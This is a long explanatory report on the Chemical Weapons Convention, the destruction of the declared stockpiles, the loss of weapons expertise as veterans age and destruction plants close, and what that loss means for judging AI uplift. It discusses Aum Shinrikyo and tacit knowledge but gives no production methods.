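# The decline of chemical weapons expertise after the stockpiles were destroyed, and who can judge AI chemical weapons risk

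## Chemical weapons, their ban and the end of the declared stockpiles

Chemical weapons are toxic chemicals that people make or keep to kill or injure, and the munitions and devices that release them. Armies first used them on a large scale in the First World War, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands of tonnes. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997, bans them and requires its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying the last stockpile that any member had declared. For some thirty years the destruction work had given specialists a reason to handle, measure and take apart real weapons. It ended at about the time AI developers and governments began to ask whether AI systems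 could help somebody make new ones.

### What counts as a chemical weapon

In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the OPCW describes the common view of a chemical weapon, a shell or bomb with poison inside, as technically correct but far too narrow. Article II of the Convention, as published by the OPCW, covers toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals that react to produce them), munitions and devices designed to do harm by releasing those chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with such munitions. Each of these is a chemical weapon on its own, so an empty chemical shell in one warehouse and a drum of agent in another are two chemical weapons, even if nobody ever brings them together.

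Under the general purpose criterion of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless somebody makes, keeps or uses it for a purpose the treaty allows, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The allowed purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. Chlorine is the standard hard case. The treaty bans its use as a weapon, but waterworks use it to make water safe, so Syria could still obtain it lawfully after joining the treaty in 2013. Most of the chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war after that date used chlorine, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention Is Stronger Than You Think* (Costanzi, 2023).

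The OPCW sorts the main agents by what they do to the body:

- **Choking agents**, such as chlorine and phosgene, injure the lungs, which then fill with fluid.
- **Blister agents**, such as sulfur mustard and lewisite, burn the skin, eyes and airways, and injure far more people than they kill.
- **Blood agents**, such as hydrogen cyanide, stop the body's cells from using oxygen.
- **Nerve agents**, such as sarin and VX, block an enzyme that the nervous system depends on, which leads to seizures and paralysis.
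- **Riot control agents**, such as tear gas, irritate the eyes and airways for a short time; police may use them, but the treaty forbids their use as a method of warfare.

Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention. The best-known example is ricin, which comes from castor beans.

### The Convention, the OPCW and the schedules

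The main treaty before the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons but not their development or stockpiling. Costanzi writes that most countries read it as a promise not to use the weapons first, so they kept producing them for retaliation. The CWC opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its 193 members agree never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also may not make military preparations to use them or help anyone else do what the treaty forbids.

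The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. The OPCW's members meet in a Conference of the States Parties, and a smaller Executive Council supervises the work between sessions. A Director-General leads the staff, called the Technical Secretariat, whose divisions include Verification and the Inspectorate. A Scientific Advisory Board follows developments in chemistry. Designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has tested and approved, analyse samples from its missions.

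Inspectors could not monitor every toxic chemical, so the Convention has three schedules, which list the chemicals that members must declare and that inspectors concentrate on. The negotiators drew them up by weighing the threat from each chemical against its commercial importance, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Current Challenges Posed by Chemical Weapons*. Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled, contains agents such as sarin, VX and sulfur mustard, which have little or no use outside weapons and protective research. Schedule 3, the least tightly controlled, includes chemicals such as phosgene that industry makes in bulk.

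The ban covers more than the chemicals listed in the schedules. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. The schedules also lag behind the development of new agents. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. The treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 only in 2019, in the first amendment of the schedules since the treaty took effect. Costanzi, a chemist, argues that the lists still have gaps. When a chemical isn't listed, someone therefore still has to judge what it does and what a person might want it for, which takes knowledge of the weapons as well as of the lists.

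### How inspectors verified destruction

A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons. It must list the quantity of each chemical, the munitions or containers that hold it, and the location of every store, with a site diagram marking the bunkers. The state may then choose any method of destruction whose result is essentially irreversible, except dumping the weapons at sea, burying them or burning them in open pits. States have mostly either incinerated the agent or neutralised it by breaking it down chemically in liquid and then treating the waste.

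Under the Convention's Verification Annex, inspectors monitored the weapons from storage through destruction. They first checked the declared inventory by counting munitions and identifying chemicals, and sealed the stores so that nobody could remove anything unnoticed. They could choose munitions for sampling and attach tamper-evident tags to them. At least four hours before a shipment left for the destruction plant, the state had to tell the team leader in writing what it contained. At the plant, inspectors checked the delivery against the records, watched the destruction, and examined what remained, including the mutilated metal from the shells. They stayed on site continuously while the plant was destroying weapons, with access to closed-circuit television, process displays and the plant's records.

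Inspecting the destruction of these weapons took 236,150 inspector days (one inspector working for one day), according to *Destruction*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. That covered 2,053 inspections of 46 destruction plants, or about 115 inspector days per inspection. Inspections of ordinary chemical plants, those that make no scheduled chemicals, are much shorter. In 2023 the OPCW carried out 128 of them in 1,142 inspector days, about nine each (OPCW, 2024). Its 31 inspections at three American destruction plants that year took 2,572 inspector days, about 83 each, even though the last munition was destroyed in early July. These figures show that OPCW inspectors spent much of their time on site around chemical weapons until 2023, but not how many people did the work or how much each of them learned.

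### Eight states and 72,304 tonnes

Eight states declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 metric tonnes. For destruction, the Convention divides chemical weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals, Category 2 covers those based on any other chemical, and Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and equipment. Category 1 accounted for 70,494 tonnes and Category 2 for the remaining 1,811 (the figures are rounded).

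The treaty gave states ten years, until April 2007, to destroy their Category 1 weapons, with extensions to 2012 at the latest. Walker (2019) writes in *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination* that the negotiators "grossly underestimated" the difficulty and the cost. Most of the table below comes from his history, except for the American tonnage, which comes from the OPCW, and the Syrian date, which comes from Costanzi.

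| State | Declared, in metric tonnes | Destruction complete |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | about 600 | 2008 |
| India | more than 1,000 | 2009 |
| Libya | about 26 of agent, plus precursors | 2014 for the agent; precursors later |
| Syria | 1,308 | January 2016 |
| Russia | about 40,000 | 2017 |
| United States | 27,770 (Category 1) | July 2023 |

Iraq, the eighth, declared remnants of earlier weapons, and the OPCW leaves their weight out of the world total. The OPCW's reports call South Korea "a State Party" at its government's request, but Walker names it. He dates the end of the Syrian programme to 2015, a little earlier than Costanzi does.

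Some small stockpiles were also hard to destroy. Albania had 16 tonnes of mustard agent, in containers with Chinese markings, in a garage in the mountains outside Tirana. When workers began to burn it in 2007, the first barrel exploded in the furnace, and the repairs made Albania the first state to miss its deadline. Syria joined the treaty during a civil war, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed more than a thousand people. Foreign ships carried most of its declared chemicals out of the country, and a crew on the American ship *Cape Ray* neutralised about half of them in the Mediterranean.

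Russia had the largest stockpile, at seven sites, and little money to destroy it. It opened its first plant in 2002, chose neutralisation throughout, and received two to three billion dollars from the United States and other countries. Walker dates the end of destruction to October 2017, but Modern Diplomacy's *Celebrating a milestone* (2017) had already reported it complete on 29 September. Either way, Russia finished five years after the treaty's final deadline.

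The United States began destroying its weapons earlier and finished later. Congress ordered the destruction in 1986, and the Army started burning weapons on Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, in 1990. The Army first planned to build three large incinerators to serve the whole country. Congress then banned the transport of the weapons across state lines, so each of the nine storage sites needed its own plant and workforce. Communities near the sites objected to incineration, and four of the nine used neutralisation instead. By 2012 the Army had finished at Johnston Atoll and at six sites on the mainland, which left Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky. Pueblo destroyed its last munition on 22 June 2023, and Blue Grass destroyed its last, an M55 rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July.

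Figures for the American stockpile mix units. The U.S. Department of Defense's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* says the stockpile once held "more than 30,000 tons". It does not name the unit for that total, but it reports the amounts at Pueblo and Blue Grass in US (short) tons, which weigh about 907 kilograms each. The OPCW's figure of 27,770 metric tonnes equals about 30,600 short tons, so the two totals agree. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, gave "nearly 30,000 metric tons", which is too high by the OPCW's count and may be a short-ton figure with the wrong label. By weight, the United States held about 39 per cent of all the Category 1 weapons that states declared.

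### Why "declared" matters

The OPCW could verify the destruction only of weapons that states had declared or that later came to light. Albania had been a member for years before it reported the garage. After Muammar Gaddafi fell, Libya declared about 500 artillery shells that his government had hidden. The total of 72,304 tonnes is therefore a sum of declarations. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) mistakenly gives it as the size of the world's declared stockpile "as of 31st August 2025", two years after the last of those weapons was destroyed.

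Four states remain outside the treaty and have declared nothing. Israel has signed it without ratifying; Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed. The EU consortium notes that some of the four are widely suspected of holding stockpiles or of being able to produce advanced weapons. Among the treaty's members, Syria appears to have kept stocks that it never declared, and Rozei reported accusations that Russia also holds secret ones. Assassins have also still had access to nerve agents. VX killed the North Korean leader's half-brother in Malaysia in 2017, and a Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020. The OPCW's Director-General said in October 2025 that he was greatly concerned by the growing number of alleged attacks (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). States are also still digging up chemical munitions from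 earlier wars, which the treaty treats separately from the stockpiles as old and abandoned chemical weapons.

Governments had been arguing since at least 2010 about how much expertise the OPCW would need once the stockpiles were gone. Üzümcü (2024), who became its Director-General that year, recalled that some members wanted to shrink the Secretariat and keep only a limited staff for routine work such as industrial inspections. The EU consortium wants the Secretariat to put more weight on industry inspectors than on weapons experts, but it also wants the OPCW to remain able to oversee destruction in case one of the four states still outside it joins. Both aims are reasonable, but the ability to oversee destruction is hard to maintain without weapons to practise on.

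### Uplift

On the day the last rocket was destroyed, the OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, listed the interaction of chemistry and biology with artificial intelligence among the developments that would test the treaty in future (OPCW, 2023). The dispute over how much difference AI makes is largely about uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do harm compared with what they could do without it. Uplift is large when a model gets a person past a step at which they would otherwise have failed, but a model that repeats what any library holds may give alarming answers and little uplift.

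Telling these cases apart requires knowing which steps people fail at in practice. Much of the practical work with chemical weapons since 1990 has been destroying them, and the destruction programmes employed many of the people who had worked with the weapons. The last American destruction plants have been closing since July 2023, and those jobs are being lost. It is therefore unclear who can now judge what an AI system adds.

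## What chemical weapons specialists know and how that knowledge is lost

The phrase "chemical weapons expert" covers people who could not do each other's jobs. A chemist who finds traces of sarin in soil may never have touched a rocket, and a technician who spent twenty years dismantling sarin rockets may know little about how the sarin was made. The destruction of the stockpiles affected these people very differently. This section divides the expertise into six families and describes where people learn each one.

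### Six families of expertise

Production and process chemistry is the skill of making an agent in quantity, to a consistent standard, without poisoning the workers. States used to teach it in weapons plants, which the Convention now forbids. Members may still make small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for protective research, so a few chemists do the synthesis on a laboratory scale. The ordinary chemical industry trains many engineers to run dangerous reactions in bulk. No lawful employer now does both. The end of the stockpiles had little effect on this skill, because workers at destruction plants only broke agent down.

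Munitions specialists know how the filling, casing, explosive and fuze of a shell or rocket fit together, and how decades in a bunker affect them. The designers learned this by building and testing weapons, and the destruction crews learned it by opening weapons that an earlier generation had designed. The crews can no longer practise on the stockpile, but old munitions keep turning up. CDC, the American public health agency, notes that some discarded and buried items remain, and that the United States also sank thousands of tons of weapons and agent at sea between 1967 and 1970. The Department of War's *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program* is a standing programme that deals with recovered munitions (the Department of Defense took its new name in 2025).

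Detection and analysis hardly depend on stockpiles. An analyst needs small reference samples, good instruments and practice at telling an agent, or what remains of it after rain and sunlight, from pesticides and fuel. Defence laboratories and the OPCW's designated laboratories offer all three. The destruction plants did give analysts steady work monitoring the air and waste for escaping agent, but that work ends when the plants close.

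Toxicologists and doctors study how agents injure the body and how to treat the injured. They learn from laboratory research and from poisonings. Some insecticides block the same enzyme as nerve agents, so a hospital doctor in a farming region may have more relevant practice than an army doctor who has never seen a nerve agent casualty. The US Army's medical research institute for chemical defence, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, still operates after the destruction of the US stockpile.

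People learned to destroy chemical weapons and handle them safely at the destruction plants. By the time the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, seven years after the first American plant started work, the United States had destroyed only 1,434 tonnes, about a twentieth of its stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Most American experience of this work therefore dates from the next quarter of a century, and many of the people who have it are still of working age. The main opportunity to learn the work ended in July 2023, when the United States finished destroying its stockpile.

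Verification and investigation are different skills. Inspectors count, seal and sample weapons under treaty rules, and they learned to do so on stockpiles that no longer exist. Investigators reconstruct an attack from soil, wreckage, patients and witnesses, and they learned far more from the war in Syria than they could have at any destruction plant. They stay in practice by examining new allegations, but the OPCW limits service to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced investigators.

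So the end of the stockpiles took away most of the training in destroying weapons and part of the training in munitions and verification, but left training in analysis and medicine largely intact. This assessment is based on what each kind of work involves, because counting specialists by skill would require records that employers have little reason to publish.

### The age of the people who made the weapons

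The dates for production are much earlier. During the 1950s the Rocky Mountain Arsenal, near Denver, made thousands of tons of sarin a year. In 1957 the military decided that it had enough and shut the plants down, according to the *United States Chemical Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. Production of unitary weapons, which hold finished agent, ended in 1968, the year CDC gives for the end of all American production. Binary munitions, which keep two less toxic chemicals apart until someone fires the weapon, came later, and the Department of War dates the end of those programmes to 1990.

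| Event in the United States | Year | Age in 2026 of someone who was 25 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin production ends | 1957 | 94 |
| Unitary production ends | 1968 | 83 |
| Binary programmes end, and the first destruction plant starts work | 1990 | 61 |
| Last stockpiled munition destroyed | 2023 | 28 |

Assuming an age of 25 in 1968 also understates how much production experience has been lost. The managers who ran a plant knew the most about it, and one who was 40 in 1968 would be 98 now. Even the 25-year-olds of 1968 had turned 80 by the time Blue Grass destroyed its last rocket in 2023, so American production experience was mostly gone well before then. The chance to gain experience in destroying the weapons ended that year, but some of the people who already have that experience are under 30.

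The two groups did overlap. Someone who was 25 in 1968 was 47 when the plant on Johnston Atoll started up, so veterans of production could have told the first destruction crews a good deal about what was in the shells and why. But nobody was making agent in bulk by then, so younger chemists had no plant where they could watch older ones work.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, the binary programme ended late enough that its youngest staff have only just reached retirement age. Some of them presumably still consult, although their plants made components rather than finished agent. Second, the ages apply only to the United States. If Syria's plants ran until it joined the treaty in 2013, a Syrian chemist who was 25 then is 38 today. States that never joined may have even younger specialists.

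### What the veterans knew that nobody wrote down

The loss of the producers matters more if other people can't learn their skills from documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), makes the best-known argument that weapons skills are hard to write down, though it concerns nuclear weapons. In their definitions, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy. Tacit knowledge is knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people pick it up by practice and by working beside someone who already has it.

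MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge survives as long as the libraries do, but skill decays when people stop practising it and can die out if no new generation takes it up. If designing a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of skill as well as physics, a long enough break in design and production, perhaps two generations, would leave the documents in place but the skill gone. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in a qualified sense, since people could still build them again but would have to reinvent much of the work instead of copying it.

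The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), takes much of its evidence from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Technological skill proved just as important there as nuclear physics, as the two sociologists later wrote in The Independent. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of the bomb to new recruits in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner warned his friend Edward Teller not to join, because he thought the rest would be "easy and obvious" once the nuclear material existed. The laboratory was first planned for 38 physicists and assistants, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Equipment that the physicists had expected to buy from the Army or the Navy did not exist, so they had to design and test most of it themselves.

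MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The designers relied on judgement they had developed and corrected through nuclear tests, and many were apprehensive about having to rely on computer simulations instead. The history of the bomb's spread also suggests that written designs don't convey all the knowledge needed to build one. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed a detailed diagram of the American design to Soviet intelligence in June 1945, yet the Soviet programme, like the British one, looks more like a reinvention than a copy.

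There are several objections to this argument. Los Alamos grew partly because its managers decided to purify plutonium on the site, which has nothing to do with tacit knowledge. In 1944 the laboratory also had to abandon one bomb design because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples the physicists had measured. They had lacked a fact, which anybody could write down once it was found. Also, five more states had exploded nuclear devices by the time of the article, and three others were able to or had once been able to, so missing skill seems to have delayed determined governments more than it stopped them.

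The definition covers both knowledge that nobody has written down and knowledge that nobody can write down. A patient interviewer could recover a lot of the first kind, and perhaps so could an AI system that had learned from enough laboratory records. Neither would get far with skills that depend on manual practice or a sense of smell. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence shows that documents were not enough, but not which kind of knowledge was missing, and how much AI could help someone make chemical weapons depends mostly on which kind it was.

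MacKenzie and Spinardi offered three cautions. Anyone starting again would know from earlier programmes how hard the task is, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work. Nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon that works, either. The point about civilian skills applies much more strongly to chemical weapons, because the chemical industry is far larger than the nuclear industry and much of what a weapons chemist needs to know is ordinary chemistry.

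American production of unitary agent ended 58 years ago, in 1968, which is about the two generations they use as a yardstick. The binary programme ended 36 years ago and has not reached that mark. The loss of this knowledge is welcome for disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge, along with the loss of materials and institutions, among the things that make it hard to go back to nuclear weapons, and the same reasoning applies to nerve agents. But the loss also leaves fewer people who can look at a set of instructions and say from experience where it would go wrong.

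### From bombs to germs to chemicals

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* begins with a list of what a nuclear programme needs. Most of the list is things other than knowledge, including money, processing plants, a test site and institutions able to manage a very large construction project. A programme short of any of these can fail, however skilled its scientists are.

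The political scientist Ouagrham-Gormley, who has done most to apply the idea to biological weapons, takes a similar view. For *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists and went through the archives of several programmes. She found that the programmes were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much money they had. Part of the reason is that microbes are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling, and behave unpredictably, so a programme relies heavily on specialists who have a feel for them. In an earlier article with the same title, she emphasised management, meaning how leaders organise the work and whether scientists can talk to and learn from each other. Secrecy makes such exchange harder, because a covert programme has to keep its own people apart. Four scholars reviewed the book in a roundtable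 from ISSF, a forum for research on international security, and agreed that it had significantly broadened the study of proliferation.

She therefore argues that new tools, including AI, do not overcome the barrier, because they demand new expertise to solve the problems they create, according to a podcast note from George Mason University (2024), where she teaches. This plausibly describes how laboratories absorbed earlier technologies, but for AI it is a forecast. She made it about biology, and AI systems have changed a great deal since. Experiments can test the forecast, and its age is a reason to check their results before relying on it.

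Her argument about management and secrecy applies fully to chemistry, since chemists in a hidden laboratory also need to learn from each other. Her argument about living things applies less well, because a chemical doesn't mutate or die in the flask, and a reaction that a competent chemist runs twice in the same way will usually give the same result. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, made this contrast in 2011 when he presented a study of a Japanese cult that had tried both biological and chemical weapons. He said biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", as quoted in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

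Danzig's claim leaves room for tacit knowledge in chemistry, because it applies only to an appropriately trained chemist, who has spent years at a bench beside other chemists. It is better read as saying that general training may provide enough of the skill needed for chemical weapons, though it may not for biological weapons. If he is right, the death of the last production veterans protects the world less than would follow from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because universities keep training people who have most of the skill.

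### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga school and became an armed doomsday sect under its leader, Shoko Asahara. It is the best evidence of how far a private group can get with written knowledge and money. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) examined its attempts to produce chemical and biological agents, and the difficulties it ran into, in *Aum Shinrikyo*. According to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, they relied heavily on interviews with leading members, some of whom were in prison or on death row.

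Aum had many members and substantial funds. It claimed up to 65,000 members, most of them in Russia, and most of the officials and experts whom US Senate staff interviewed put the total between 40,000 and 60,000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). The Senate staff described its recruitment as highly technical, but nearly all of the members had nothing to do with the weapons teams. The cult's sarin factory, which it disguised as a shrine near Mount Fuji, cost 10 million dollars, according to Crime Library's *False Prophet*. Crime Library is a true-crime website and therefore a weak source for this figure, which covers only one building.

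Aum used these resources to make sarin, which it released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. CNAS puts the deaths from the two attacks at 20. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in the Tokyo attack alone, based on the number of victims who received benefit payments under a later relief law.

The factory is the less familiar part of the story. Danzig and colleagues distinguish production in the laboratory, where the cult succeeded, from production in the factory, where it failed. The cult never got a plant working on anything like the scale it wanted. Crime Library credits the building with a capacity of two tons a day and says that Asahara had ordered 70 tons, but these figures describe the cult's goals. The attacks used what its chemists had made on a smaller scale. The physicists at Los Alamos also expected the engineering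 to be the easy part, but they had a government behind them and could add 3,000 people.

Aum's biological weapons program achieved almost nothing. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau 2001) concludes that the cult failed to create a weapon that could cause mass casualties, despite impressive resources and dedicated, highly motivated staff. Danzig's team found that other bacteria contaminated the cult's cultures and that one device for spreading anthrax "spouted like a whale". They also found that a member fell into a vat of what the cult believed to be botulinum toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of botulism. Seiichi Endo, who led the work, was a virologist trying to grow bacteria. Some of these failures show the importance of tacit knowledge, but others show only that Asahara had put the wrong specialist in charge.

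Poor management hurt the cult as much as poor science did. Senior leaders ran the programmes themselves and even drove the trucks, which kept the secret within a small circle. But they exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he often made decisions with a false picture of what worked. The Japanese police were "remarkably lax", according to the study, yet their occasional attention frightened the cult into shelving its programmes several times. This fits Ouagrham-Gormley's account of covert programmes, which includes Aum as an example. Danzig found it striking that the cult's leaders kept returning to these weapons after so many failures.

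The Aum case alone proves that a group outside any government could make a nerve agent and kill with it, using trained chemists and equipment from the open market. Anyone who claims that tacit knowledge puts chemical weapons beyond the reach of private groups has to account for the Tokyo attack. The cult's failed factory is weaker evidence, because another group might not fail in the same way. The cult suffered from inexperience, haste, secrecy, flattery and fear of the police all at once, and there is no way to test which mattered most.

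One case also cannot establish a rate. After the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures in the United States predicted a terrorist attack with mass casualties, using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisited those predictions a quarter of a century after Aum's attacks. No attack on the predicted scale had occurred within the decade. This suggests that a group with the recipe is still far from having a weapon, but the result would be the same if very few groups had wanted to try.

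Aum's chemists were already trained and had no AI system to consult, so their success in the laboratory cannot show how much of that training a model could replace for someone who lacks it. Their failure in the factory does at least show one place where trained people with money got stuck, and an assessor would want to know whether a model could have helped them past it.

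## The American destruction workforce after July 2023

Nearly 3,000 people worked at the last two American destruction plants in the summer of 2023. WEKU (2023), a public radio station in Kentucky, reported 1,466 workers at Blue Grass in July. KOAA's *What's the future for Pueblo Chemical Depot*, a television report from a few days before Pueblo finished, gave a figure of roughly 1,500 there. All of these jobs should be gone by about 2028, but the job losses are a poor measure of lost expertise because many of the workers did jobs that exist at any plant handling hazardous chemicals.

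### Who employed them

Private companies employed most of the plant workers. The Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives (PEO ACWA), a Department of War office in Maryland, chose and supervised the contractors. Bechtel National and Parsons ran Blue Grass as a joint venture, with Amentum, Battelle Memorial Institute and GP Strategies as subcontractors, according to PEO ACWA's *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026). Bechtel also led the team at Pueblo, where PEO ACWA's *Pueblo Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026) lists its partners as Amentum, Battelle and GP Strategies.

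A separate Army organisation, the Chemical Materials Activity (CMA), looked after the weapons until the plants could take them. Its local units, Blue Grass Chemical Activity and Pueblo Chemical Depot, guarded the bunkers and delivered the munitions. CMA had also destroyed about 90 per cent of the American stockpile at seven other sites by January 2012, according to PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026).

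Layoff notices show some of the jobs involved. Battelle, which ran the laboratory at Blue Grass and monitored the plant for escaping agent, had 245 employees there in February 2025, according to a Lexington Herald-Leader report that Stars and Stripes republished. That was about a fifth of everyone on the site. K99's *Major Layoffs Coming to Colorado This Summer* reported that an Amentum notice of June 2025 covered 92 jobs at Pueblo, including mechanical technicians, ordnance technicians and control-room operators. A second notice covered 135 more, mostly support crew and plant operators, according to KMAX 94.3's *Another Round of Layoffs Announced in Colorado*. Plants of this kind also need process engineers, safety officers and medical staff.

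### What the work taught

At both plants, automated machines took most munitions apart in roughly the reverse order of their assembly and drained the agent, which operators then neutralised. When the process ran smoothly, this was repetitive industrial work. Blue Grass destroyed 101,764 munitions in just over four years, an average of nearly 70 a day.

The crews probably learned most from munitions that did not behave as their designers had planned. At Blue Grass, the mustard agent in many shells had partly solidified, so the automated line could not handle them. The contractors installed a detonation chamber for the mustard shells, and later a larger one for nerve agent rockets unfit for the main plant. Before the plant opened, a special operation between 2007 and 2009 had dealt with three deteriorating steel containers of sarin. People who solved such problems know how agents, casings and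 explosives change over decades in storage, which drawings from the 1950s could not show.

The other main lesson was how to work safely near agent. Between July 2023 and April 2026, workers at Blue Grass entered contaminated areas almost 1,500 times in full protective suits and more than 3,000 times in masks, according to PEO ACWA's *Blue Grass Main Plant Demolition Begins in Kentucky* (2026). They used air monitoring to check whether a room was clean. The Army calls its wider set of rules for this work chemical surety. According to *Blue Grass Chemical Activity cases colors after historic zero-fail mission* (Lobos, 2026), surety at the depot covered safe storage, security against theft, screening of staff for reliability, inspections and emergency response.

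### The run-down at Blue Grass

Staff numbers at Blue Grass fell slowly at first, because the plant still had contaminated waste to destroy and rooms to clean. Ron Hink, the contractors' project manager, told WEKU in September 2023 that it would be more than a year before significant numbers left. The first layoff notices came in the last quarter of 2024. By March 2025 the plant had 1,179 workers, and four of the five companies had filed the mass-layoff notices that federal law requires of large employers. WEKU's *Operations at Blue Grass Army Depot’s chemical weapons plant continue to scale* (2025) reported about 170 layoffs at Bechtel that month, leaving around 1,000 people at the plant.

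People left more slowly than the notices indicated. Amentum planned to lay off 90 people on 27 March, and Battelle planned to eliminate all 245 of its positions within two weeks from 24 April. Those cuts alone would have left 844 workers, but more than 900 were still on the project in June, according to WEKU's *Blue Grass Army Depot expects to add jobs following chemical weapons destruction* (2025). Battelle may have kept some of its people past the announced date, or another contractor may have hired them. The plant still needed air monitoring because it continued destroying contaminated warheads until September.

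The count for September 2025 is also uncertain. Snyder (2025), in *Blue Grass Army Depot’s chemical weapons plant nearly finished destroying secondary waste*, reported 886 workers at the start of the month, with around 200 due to leave later that month. Ten days later, WEKU's *Blue Grass Army Depot’s chemical weapons disposal plant finishes destroying secondary waste* (2025) gave 886 as the number remaining after those 200 had left. Snyder's version is more likely, because WEKU's would mean that the workforce grew from a little over 900 in June to nearly 1,100 in August. If so, about 690 people remained by the autumn, less than half the number in July 2023.

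WEKU expected the next large cut in spring 2026. PEO ACWA's March 2026 overviews give each plant's peak workforce but not its current one, so there is no official 2026 headcount to compare with the earlier figures.

Wheaton (2026), in *Chemical stockpile destruction milestone leaves lasting legacy*, reported that the Army ended the plant's surety status on 1 December 2025 and that of Blue Grass Chemical Activity on 10 December. Demolition of the main plant began on 15 April 2026, and the Army deactivated Blue Grass Chemical Activity on 24 June. PEO ACWA expects the demolition to finish in 2027 and the whole closure to end in fiscal 2028, which runs to September 2028. In July 2023 defence officials had expected the remaining work to take about two more years and cost 2.5 billion dollars, according to Garamone (2023), in *DOD destroys last chemical weapons in arsenal*.

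### The same steps at Pueblo

The Army deactivated Pueblo Chemical Depot on 12 September 2024, almost two years before its counterpart in Kentucky. A smaller organisation, Chemical Materials Activity-West, took over to support the closure, according to the U.S. Army's *Pueblo Chemical Depot Deactivation Ends 82-Year Legacy* (2024).

| | Blue Grass, Kentucky | Pueblo, Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Peak workforce | more than 1,500 | more than 1,600 |
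| Workforce in mid-2023 | 1,466 | roughly 1,500 |
| Last munition destroyed | 7 July 2023 | 22 June 2023 |
| Army storage unit deactivated | 24 June 2026 | 12 September 2024 |
| Expected end of closure | fiscal 2028 | fiscal 2028 |

Pueblo's job losses have to be estimated from layoff notices, which the website WARNTracker collects. Its *Amentum Layoff* page lists a series of Amentum cuts at Pueblo between September 2024 and October 2025, each of between 11 and 135 people. Its *Pueblo WIB* page gives totals for the Pueblo area of 636 workers at Amentum and 493 at Battelle, which add up to 1,129, or about 70 per cent of the plant's peak workforce. This figure is only a rough guide, because the totals cover all years and the Kentucky notices did not match the number of people who left.

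### Where the workers went

No one has published a count of what jobs the workers took next. The contractors held job fairs, and several hundred people came to the one just before the September 2025 layoffs at Blue Grass. They also offered classes in interviewing and writing CVs. Bechtel's *Pueblo Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* describes a similar scheme in Colorado, called Total Workforce Planning, to place workers in related industries. The federal government added a $2 million retraining grant in June 2025, which also covered 250 workers at a nearby factory that was closing, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor awards $2M to Kentucky to help workers affected* (2025). Divided among those workers and the estimated 1,500 people affected at the plant, the grant came to a little over $1,100 each.

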